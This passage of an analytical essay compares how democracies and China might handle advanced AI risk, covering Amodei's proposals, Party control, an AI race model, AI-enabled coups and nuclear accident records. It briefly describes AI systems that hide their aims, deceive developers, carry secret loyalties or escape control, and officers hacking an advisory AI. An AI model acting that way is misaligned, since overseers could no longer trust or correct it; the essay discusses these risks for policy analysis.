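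Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of both AI companies, including his own, and authoritarian countries that only host large data centres. He argues that the normal safeguards against turning an army or intelligence service on its own citizens may fail if AI lets a few people run it. He adds that those safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

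So he proposes limits for democracies too, arguing that they should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

| Use of AI | What Amodei would allow a democracy |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of its own population | Nothing |
| Mass propaganda aimed at its own population | Nothing |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Use in defence, with great caution and safeguards against control by a handful of people |
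| Strategic decision-making | Use in defence, with close scrutiny and guardrails |

Existing law might not enforce the first of these limits. Amodei thinks the American constitution would probably allow the government to record every public conversation. No agency could have sorted through so many recordings in the past, but AI could transcribe them all and work out most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent such surveillance.

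Amodei's argument is strong on misuse by states, because a government with independent courts and a real opposition faces more obstacles to doing these things. It is weaker as a prediction about any particular country. If a lead in AI could last indefinitely, the risk depends on how the leading country will be governed decades from now, and V-Dem has just stopped classing the United States as a liberal democracy. Amodei's own proposals imply that present safeguards are inadequate. On his account, a democratic lead would be safer only if the democracy also adopted new limits on itself, and the pressure to win may make it less willing to do so.

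Amodei also has a commercial interest. Restrictions on chips hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes a contract with the American defence department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's model also ran on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. The Decoder's reporter found no direct contradiction with Amodei's limits but thought his products could help strengthen autocracy at home. Amodei does list companies like his own among the threats. His factual premises still need checking, especially the claim that a lead would be decisive and permanent.

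Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale Law School, doubts that China and the United States differ as sharply as Amodei's ranking suggests. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, he agrees with another Anthropic founder, Jack Clark, that AI built in authoritarian countries will be bound up with authoritarianism. But he thinks AI built elsewhere can have authoritarian effects too, and he cites American officials' requests that technology companies identify people who criticised immigration officers online. He sees the difference between the two countries as increasingly "one of proportion rather than kind". That is compatible with the view that institutions shape the danger, since differences of proportion can be enormous. Bequelin himself reports estimates that China detained up to a tenth of the 11 million non-Han people in Xinjiang.

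### A ruling party that fears its own technology

The comparison may favour China on loss of control. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, gave a reason in a May 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. They were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Shih thinks the Chinese Communist Party is very afraid that somebody, inside or outside the Party, will use AI to take its power away, so it wants a way to stop everything if necessary.

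Shih drew partly on a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for technology. In Shih's summary, Ding said China should invest in AI but could not go all out before it knew what the brakes were. Shih expects the Party to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping it in an emergency. He is "all but certain" that the AI company DeepSeek already has such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company does. In the United States, he said, private companies drive development, and with one or two exceptions they simply keep investing to reach AGI as soon as possible.

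Some people who fear loss of control infer from Shih's account that a party obsessed with keeping power has an excellent reason to stop an AI system that might take it. The Party would have this reason even if it didn't care about humanity or its own citizens, and the more selfish it is, the more reliable the motive. An American administration, by contrast, may be reluctant to interfere with private companies and may lack the technical knowledge to see when it should. It might act only after a whistleblower had caused a public outcry, and by then the system could have escaped.

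The Party can also act at once, like the single ruler in the earlier example, who did not need three bodies to agree. It does not need a majority in a legislature, and companies cannot delay its orders for years in independent courts. It would struggle to deny responsibility for a disaster. Bequelin observes that because the Party claims to lead everything, people hold it responsible for what AI does to society, whereas Western governments can blame technical complexity or the pressure of competition.

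People who make this argument add that China has already accepted slower progress for the sake of other goals. They point to its refusal of advanced American chips in order to build up its own chip industry, and to publicity for court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. Those examples show that the government can restrain companies when it wants to, but not that it would do so for safety, because self-sufficiency and avoiding unrest are familiar Party aims.

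The argument also has gaps. Shih inferred how the Party would behave from its record with the internet, and his example of a reason to shut down AI was that it spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Staff who watch for forbidden content might miss a system that behaved well while it pursued other aims. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, told GZERO Media that China may be dangerously overconfident in its ability to control the technology. If he is right, officials might allow greater risks because they wrongly believed they could shut a system down.

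The Party's fear of losing power could even work against safety. Shih says the Party will accept deaths and slower growth rather than give up control by, for instance, making scientists more independent. Suppose an AI system made surveillance and censorship much more effective, and independent scientists warned that it was unsafe. To stop it, the Party would have to give up a tool of control and defer to outside experts, both of which go against its usual priorities. The Party's self-interest reliably favors safety only when its leaders see the system as a threat to themselves.

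### Warnings that travel up but not out

A government can stop a dangerous system only if someone tells it about the danger. In reply to Shih, defenders of the institutions view argue that officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, since whoever reports a failure may take the blame for it. The Chinese famine may be a better example than Chernobyl, the usual one. Mao Zedong later said, in a passage Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". By democracy he meant criticism within the communist system, not competitive elections, but he was describing the loss of information on which Sen's argument depends.

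Shih describes conditions in today's China that could produce the same problem. President Xi leads many of the small groups in which officials settle policy, and nearly all the other members rank below him, so nobody seriously argues with him. An official who seems to be pursuing a slightly different agenda risks a purge. Bequelin adds that officials' careers depend on measured performance and that some manipulate the data. Someone monitoring an AI project that Xi wanted to succeed would have good reason to hesitate to report that it was out of control.

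But Shih also says that experts at lower levels have many channels for informing the leadership, and people who have lectured to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, told him that the questions afterwards were unscripted. He blames bad policy less on ignorance than on the Party's determination to keep power. A frightened engineer at a Chinese company might therefore be able to get a private warning to someone powerful, but could expect punishment for warning the public.

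Warnings that reach only a country's leaders are enough if the leaders understand the problem, want to fix it and can do so alone. But if the leaders are causing the harm, the only people who learn of it are those who want it to continue. Such warnings also do little for other countries. If an AI system in Beijing deceived its developers in a new way, a secret report to the Party would not help engineers in California who might be about to make the same mistake.

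A serious AI failure would probably be harder to keep secret for long in the United States than in China. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online discussion among people concerned about AI risk, one contributor argues that censorship would make reckless behaviour harder to discover in China. ("CCP" stands for the Chinese Communist Party and "USG" for the American government.) Another replies that the top AI companies publish little wherever they are. An American company can keep its internal tests to itself, but its employees can resign and talk to a reporter, and a legislator can demand answers.

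An authoritarian government could also allow more reporting about AI than about politics. Myhrvold-Hanssen credits Nigeria's relatively free newspapers with helping to fight a famine in 1973–74, when the country had little political pluralism. But the government would have difficulty limiting this freedom to AI, since a report about a dangerous AI system is often also a report about the official who approved it.

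The two political systems may therefore fail at different points. Suppose American institutions have an 80% chance of bringing a dangerous AI system to the government's attention, but the government then stops it only 45% of the time. Suppose China's leaders have only a 40% chance of hearing about such a system, but stop it 90% of the time when they do. Each country would then stop 36% of dangerous AI systems. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why neither American openness nor the Party's readiness to act is enough to tell us which country is safer. In this example, the United States would gain most from stronger powers to stop companies, and China from better protection for people who report problems.

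### Whose values would be better in the long run

A country might be good at preventing a catastrophe and still use AI badly afterwards. If people keep control of AGI, its owner may gain enough power to shape the world for a very long time, and the owner's values would then matter a great deal. The online discussion began with this problem, when a citizen of neither the United States nor China asked why people assume that AGI aligned with the American government would be better than AGI aligned with the Chinese one, and what life would be like for a foreigner under each.

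Sen's argument gives foreigners little reason to feel safe. Democratic governments neglected hungry people in Bihar and southern Sudan partly because they did not need those people's votes, and foreigners have no vote at all. American courts, newspapers and elections protect Americans best. They would help the rest of the world only indirectly, for example if American voters cared about people abroad or if checks at home made it harder for one person to seize control of the AGI.

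One contributor to an online debate expects China to share the wealth from AGI more fairly than the United States would, because American productivity gains have mostly gone to the rich for decades. Another answers that Xi has spoken against "welfarism" and prefers investing in industrial and military strength to helping consumers. The second contributor also points out that Americans can change their government every four years and could turn to redistribution if AI took their jobs. These are opinions, but the point about elections depends only on whether later voters can replace today's American leaders, not on whether those leaders are generous.

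That ability could disappear. A president who controlled AGI might use it to stay in office, and people who reach high office in any system tend to want power. The comparison would then be between two small groups of rulers, and America's democratic past would matter mainly through the habits and laws it left behind. The case for American control therefore depends on whether the country's institutions would survive the arrival of AGI, which is a separate question from whether they work well now.

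A future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party might be less cruel than the party's present record suggests. Rulers who could never lose power might tolerate more dissent, since speech would no longer threaten them, and AI might help planners avoid errors on the scale of the Great Leap Forward, which led to the famine of 1958–61. But authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because they felt secure. The more lasting harm could be to moral progress. Many people now condemn slavery and the subjection of women, which earlier generations accepted, and our descendants may condemn things we accept. If a single party's doctrine became permanent, humanity might never discover those mistakes.

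This claim is about institutions, not Chinese culture, and the usual evidence for it is Taiwan. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage but has become a pluralistic democracy that is far more open to new moral and political ideas. It also spent decades under one-party rule and martial law before it democratised, so we can compare it with its own past as well as with the mainland. But Taiwan is only one case, and its greater wealth when it democratised and its dependence on American protection could also help explain the difference.

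Sen gives a more specific example of debate changing values. In the Indian state of Kerala, the fertility rate fell without coercion to 1.7 children per woman, below China's 1.9 at the time. Sen attributes the fall largely to public discussion of how large families affected young women, helped by high literacy. But all Indian states had elections and a free press, and most did not match Kerala. Myhrvold-Hanssen attributes Kerala's success in reducing poverty to land reform and education, not to greater political freedom. Open debate may be necessary for some kinds of moral progress, but the comparison with other states suggests that it achieves much less where many people cannot read or take part.

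People can agree about which country is better at preventing a catastrophe and still disagree about which should lead. Suppose a Chinese-led project had an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then produce a future worth 50 on a scale from 0 (catastrophe) to 100, while an American-led project had a 60% chance and would produce a future worth 90. The expected value would be 40 for the Chinese project and 54 for the American one, so a person could fully accept Shih's argument and still prefer an American lead. If the American future were worth only 60, its expected value would fall to 36, and the same person would prefer a Chinese lead.

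In practice, nobody can choose one project and cancel the other. A contributor to the discussion observes that the realistic alternatives are closer to AGI in the United States followed by AGI in China 6 to 12 months later, or the same sequence with a gap of 3 to 6 months. If both countries build AGI and neither stops the other, the world avoids catastrophe only if both projects do. Using the figures above and assuming the two risks are independent, the chance of that is 48%, whichever country finishes first.

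## How rivalry between states and AI itself can outweigh the political system

A country's laws and elections do not bind its rivals. Defenders of the rivalry view think this can matter more than how any one country is ruled, because a government or company that expects a competitor to go ahead will take risks it would otherwise refuse. This pressure affects cautious democracies as well as reckless dictatorships. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contains an early version of the argument, in which states and companies feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to survive. Each may gain in the short term by doing so, but all end up in greater danger.

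AI could also outweigh the political system by changing it. If AI let a leader govern and fight without other people's help, a country that began building advanced AI as a democracy might no longer be one when it finished.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, in which states that arm for their own protection make one another less safe, can arise between two democracies or two dictatorships as well as between states with different political systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons why AI could make it worse.

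Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, but they cannot reliably measure its AI. Two governments could therefore go to war because each believed it was stronger. They might also fear a sudden change in the balance of power. If AI speeds up its own development, a rival could quickly gain a decisive advantage, perhaps by learning to locate nuclear submarines or shoot down every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligent system designed them. But a government that wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

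Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would deliberately start a war to stop the other's AI programme, because both have nuclear weapons and many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very fast. An AI race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

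Faster weapons leave leaders less time to decide, which could tempt them to hand nuclear decisions to AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. Rendall and colleagues expect automation to appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground, and such states could have any form of government.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. For example, a country whose hospitals use better software does not threaten its neighbours. The security dilemma applies mainly to military AI and to the fear that one country will gain a lasting advantage over all the others.

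### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The higher *μ* is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking, and the less a team gains by cutting precautions.

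Unlike a single developer, teams also care who wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous if it won, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is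 at least *en*, they choose complete safety.

With *μ* = 1, the formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

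In these examples, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is only *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead in capability over the second team. A team will cut precautions to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind, which it can't tell without information about capability.

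The model shows that teams can create a high risk of disaster even though they all want to avoid it and none is unusually careless or cruel. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of *μ* and the model assumes that every team understands exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are.

### Where the political system could enter

The model does not include regime type, so two democracies that feared each other's success would behave in it exactly like a democracy and a dictatorship with the same fear. But a country's political system could affect several of the model's numbers.

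The political system could affect enmity, because people may fear a dictatorship's victory more than a democracy's. It could also affect what the teams know. A company usually knows its own capability, and a free press makes it harder to hide that from rivals. In the table, this openness lowers the danger when *e* is 0.5 and makes no difference when *e* is 1. But it can raise the danger if skill matters more. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 42%. Openness could also let developers learn from one another's safety failures, which the model leaves out. A government might also reduce the number of teams by merging its companies into one project, or set a minimum level of safety by law.

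Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions imply that such a law can help even if it binds only one side, though they do not consider this case. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 that know nobody's capability, and suppose a law forces one of them to be completely safe. The other team can now win more easily, so its best reply is to take fewer risks, raising its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The team bound by the law wins only a third of the time instead of half, but its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 33%, because its AI no longer fails.

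A safety law can lead a rival to raise its own safety level only if the rival believes the law is in force. The rival has reason for doubt, because once it had raised its safety level, the first team could do even better by secretly cutting its own precautions. Independent courts and reporters might make a safety law more believable to foreigners than a ruling party's private order, although a new legislature could repeal the law. Political institutions could therefore matter even in a race, by making a country's promises credible.

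### Five developers

One country's good institutions may do little to reduce global risk if most of the danger comes from elsewhere. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls only to 4.4%. If it eliminated its risk entirely, the total would still be 3.9%.

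This result assumes that the five developers' failures are independent. If all five used the same flawed safety method, they might fail in the same year, and the total risk would be closer to 1%. Halving one developer's risk would then achieve almost nothing. The developers also react to one another. If the cautious developer's restraint encouraged the other four to hurry, and their risk rose from 1% to about 1.13% each, the benefit would disappear. In the race model, however, the rival became safer, so restraint could either raise or lower the others' risk.

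The developers' location also matters. If all five were in one country and its government made each halve its risk, the total would fall to 2.5%. The actual situation was close to this in April 2025, when Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* described all the frontier developers as American. As long as the most dangerous projects are in one country, that country's institutions can protect everyone. They lose much of this power as developers elsewhere catch up.

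### Democracy against autocracy as a reason to race

Governments and companies can increase hostility by how they describe a rival. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an opinion essay in the American magazine Current Affairs, argues that Amodei's call for democracies to lead in AI encourages an arms race by dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It compares his proposed alliance of democracies with the alliances that preceded the First World War. It also points out that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people. The essay argues that foreigners should ask whether a state is aggressive, and that by this measure the United States is far more dangerous than China.

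The distinction is useful because a government can be brutal at home and cautious abroad. The conclusion about China is less certain, because a country's past wars partly reflect the power it had at the time, and a government with a decisive lead in AI would have more power than any before it.

Companies have also used the rivalry to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples from several years of lobbying. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on President Trump's AI plan, and contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with the Chinese Communist Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted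 Cruz, who wanted America to beat China through innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules, and says the race is used to argue against regulation in China too. When the American plan came out, opening with the claim of a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that it made safety guardrails much harder to argue for in China.

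China may not be racing towards AGI. Transformer reports that its AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state effort would require. The heads of several Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have much less money. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. If so, the US government could regulate the competitors itself, and the absence of a world government does not justify its failure to do so.

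These sources are less independent than they look. Transformer's article is based on a paper its author wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the same claim. China's leaders could also change their minds or keep a project secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to race if American officials keep insisting that it is already racing.

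### The cost of falling behind

People who want the United States to stay ahead reply that losing the race could be a disaster too. If the winner could dominate every other country, fear of a rival's victory would be justified, and friendlier language would not remove it. Rendall and colleagues also count being overtaken among the three dangers of a race, along with war and loss of control.

A lead might even make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment. The race model partly supports this argument. When everyone knows every team's capability and *e* is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one with an advantage of 0.6 chooses 0.6. Reducing enmity also increases safety. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader with an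 advantage of 0.2 doubles its safety level to 0.4.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could use a lead in this way. China might attack before America finished, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligent system would share human aims. In the model, the leader uses its whole advantage for safety because it knows exactly how great the danger is. A government that didn't believe in the danger would have no reason to slow down, however far ahead it was. So the argument for a lead depends on the judgement of the people who hold that lead. An American lead could also give somebody the means to become a dictator at home.

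### When rulers no longer need people

A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, delay it or tell a reporter. Suppose a plot requires 100 people, and each of them independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that all 100 keep quiet is 0.6%. If AI did most of the work and the plot required only five people, the chance that all five keep quiet would be 77%.

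In a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They have in mind systems far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

The first is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. During a conflict with another country, for example, a president might demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers in a hurry might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first. The robots could then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots could change that without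 replacing the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

The head of an AI company could also order the systems that do its research to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Some of those systems might eventually run military equipment, and an army that inspected them carefully could still miss the loyalty if the company understood AI much better than the inspectors did. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover.

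The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They might use it to hack an army's robots, or to design weapons and build them in automated factories before anyone noticed. They might not even need robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI system that advises the armed forces, and it tells everyone at the same moment that a coup has already succeeded. A president might instead use the AI to win elections and find legal ways to remove each check on his power.

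Rivalry between states makes an AI-enabled coup more likely. Competing armies have an incentive to deploy robots before the safeguards are ready, and a government that fears foreign spies has a reason to restrict the best AI to a few officials. If a coup took place in the country that led the world in AI, the coup's leaders might gain control over other countries as well.

Forethought says its account of the danger applies under any political system, and the heads of AI companies could threaten a dictator as well as a president. But loyal machines would protect a dictator already in office. Many authoritarian rulers have lost power because their generals or guards turned against them, so replacing those people with AI could make a dictatorship more stable while making a democracy less stable.

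The argument depends on who trains the AI systems. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better defence than soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed. But unlike soldiers, who each decide separately, thousands of copies of one AI system are likely to make the same decision. A mistake in its training, or a deliberate change, would affect every copy.

### Why automation might threaten democracies most

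A democracy could also decline without a coup if its most powerful people no longer needed everyone else. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why modern democracy arose and lasted. It focuses on cases where rulers gave up power voluntarily, and finds three main reasons why they might have done so. Growing equality gave poorer people less reason to demand heavy taxes on the rich, so the rich had less to lose by giving them the vote. Governments needed large armies, and most European laws that gave everyone the vote date from around major wars. Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain for rights in return.

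AI could weaken all three. If machines did most of the work, their owners might become much richer than everyone else, so they would have more to lose from redistribution and get less from the population in return. Von Knebel considers the automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest threat to democracy, and thinks robot armies and easier repression would contribute. He compares the possible result to the Gulf states, where oil-rich governments provide services to their citizens but give them little power.

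Democracies might lose some of their advantages over dictatorships as well. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, but AI might let a central government do so. Von Knebel also expects dictatorships to have fewer scruples about using autonomous weapons, and sees no reason why democracies would innovate better once machines did the research.

His evidence is mostly about the past, and he acknowledges that it is hard to generalise from so few cases. Democracy may also outlast the reasons for introducing it. Americans kept the vote after the United States ended conscription in 1973. But the government still needed volunteers, workers and taxpayers, so this example does not show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

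The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an extreme version in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He expects politicians to give AI companies their own, looser laws because of international competition and the desire for growth. The companies could then absorb much of the economy and become part of the security state. Once the elite had AI and robots and no longer needed ordinary workers and soldiers, it would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho thinks this outcome is unlikely but bad enough to prepare for. In this scenario, rivalry between states would damage democracy without a war, because the fear of losing to an authoritarian country would create companies that make elections matter less.

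### Safeguards and the institutions they need

Forethought recommends safeguards that would keep any small group from controlling the most capable AI. Developers would train their AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers and require more than one person's approval for important orders. Companies would tell legislators from all major parties what their systems could do, and the law would protect employees who reported abuses.

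Forethought designed these measures for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply elsewhere. An authoritarian ruler would want some of them for his own protection, such as checking that a company has not built a hidden loyalty into his army's robots, and buying from several suppliers so that none of them could overthrow him. A ruling party that fears losing power to its own technology, as Shih says the Chinese Communist Party does, might enforce such rules strictly.

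Protecting people from their ruler is much harder without liberal institutions. A robot that always obeys the law offers little protection if the president can change the law overnight, and requiring three officials to approve an order achieves nothing if he can dismiss all three. An auditor who discovers that the army's AI is personally loyal to the president needs to be able to tell someone he does not control, such as a court, a newspaper or an opposition party.

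Democratic leaders could remove safeguards too, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might do so on the way to taking power. It still expects safeguards to help, for two reasons. A leader would need another party's consent to change some of them, such as terms in a contract with an AI company. And many people who would take power given an easy opportunity might never try if safeguards kept them from getting one. The second reason applies to any country, but only if somebody introduces the safeguards before a leader has a motive to block them.

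Some measures that would make a race safer would also make a coup easier. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, because fewer competitors usually means less pressure to cut precautions. A single national project could also spend more on safety and guard its AI better against theft. But Forethought advises against creating one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because its leaders would have far better AI than anyone who might try to check them. Sharing the AI more widely would reduce that danger but could give it to the few people who Bostrom worries would use it destructively. Forethought suggests giving the public access to most capabilities and having several government bodies oversee the most dangerous ones. International inspections or an agreement to slow down could reduce the pressure to race without concentrating AI development in one project, but governments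 would have to accept close monitoring.

### Regime type as an effect of AI

The institutions view usually treats the political system as a factor in how much harm AI does. If Forethought and von Knebel are right, AI also affects the political system, so a country's present institutions are a poor guide to how it will use AI later. Suppose AI gave every democracy a 3% chance each year of becoming authoritarian, and none recovered. After 20 years, about 46% of them would be authoritarian. Helping today's democracies win the AI race in order to make the world safer would then have nearly an even chance of leaving the technology with an authoritarian government.

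Safeguards could make that figure much lower, and Forethought thinks they could make the risk of a coup very low. The possibility of a coup still complicates comparisons between countries. If authoritarian states use more AI surveillance, this may be because such governments choose it, or because surveillance helped them become authoritarian or stay in power.

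## The record of nuclear, biological and industrial accidents

Democracies and dictatorships have both run nuclear reactors, germ laboratories and chemical plants, so the three views can be checked against their accidents. The same questions apply to each accident: what failed, who already knew about the weakness, how long the public waited for the truth, and what changed afterwards.

### Three reactors and a pesticide plant

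On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from a reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Thinking the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A strong containment building kept in nearly all the radiation.

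The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at a plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but noticed it in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its customers, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which an investigative office of the US Congress reviewed eight inquiries, found that the nuclear regulator had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and thought most of them unimportant. The public heard of the accident within hours, although the company running the plant at first played it down. Afterwards the industry improved operators' training and set up a body to inspect its own plants.

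The Soviet accident at Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, began with a test for which operators had pulled almost all the control rods out of a reactor. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons, which slows the chain reaction. A length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, hung below it. When the operators ordered an emergency shutdown, the rods moved down and the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which at first sped up the reaction there. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency judged in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that this was probably a decisive factor, though nobody knows for certain what started the surge in power.

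Soviet engineers had discovered the flaw in Chernobyl's reactor design in 1983, at a plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also pointed to dangerous instability, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know its causes. Better information would not necessarily have helped, since the IAEA also found that the Soviet Union had failed to act on the lessons American investigators had published about Three Mile Island.

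The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* described how Soviet scientists admitted some design faults at a meeting in Vienna that August. But they mostly blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods, which Soviet experts first acknowledged in 1987. Their account partly misled Western experts. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the IAEA group's first report endorsed the emphasis on human error. The group corrected itself only in 1992, when it found that several of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rules. By then Soviet engineers had sped up the shutdown system, changed the fuel and given operators a display of the reactor's safety margin. An authoritarian state could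 therefore repair its reactors while still misleading foreigners about why they needed repair.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, a rich democracy. The water cut off the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. In 2008 engineers at the owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the main buildings stood only 10 metres above the sea. The company ordered more studies instead of building defences. It gave the estimate to the regulator four days before the tsunami. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Onagawa station, closer to the epicentre, survived because its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea at one engineer's insistence. Both companies worked under the same government and the same regulator.

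TEPCO spoke of "core damage" for two months before it admitted the meltdowns, although it could have confirmed them within three days by following its own manual, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2016, lawyers appointed by the company reported that its president during the accident had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". His successor told reporters, "I would say it was a coverup," according to CTV News. The lawyers were less sure that it was a coverup, because TEPCO had published radiation data from the reactors throughout. They thought the former president believed that the prime minister's office wanted to approve any announcement of a meltdown. *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown* reports the politicians' denials. A later inquiry by TEPCO and the prefecture of Niigata, where the company has another nuclear plant, found that the office had not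 given any instruction about the word.

Japan's failures at Fukushima received a great deal of scrutiny. International House of Japan (2026) lists investigations by the government, the parliament, an academic society, TEPCO and an independent commission. The parliament's commission, the first in the country's constitutional history, called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO and its regulators. Japan then created a more independent regulator and temporarily shut down every reactor.

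In all three countries, someone had known about the weakness for years, and the people in charge had done too little about it. The democracies disclosed more and investigated more freely, but only after the accidents. The IAEA group blamed the Soviet Union for lacking a strong, independent regulator that could resist pressure for production, and a parliamentary commission in Japan, a democracy, made nearly the same criticism of its own country.

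The amount of radiation that escaped is weak evidence about political systems. Chernobyl lacked the kind of containment building that protected Pennsylvania. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Soviet officials indicated that engineers had designed the reactor around the limits of Soviet heavy industry. A poor democracy might have made the same compromise. In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in democratic India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people, far more than died immediately at Chernobyl. India's free press had carried warnings about the plant by a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, since 1982, but nobody with the power to close it heeded them.

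### Two leaks from laboratories

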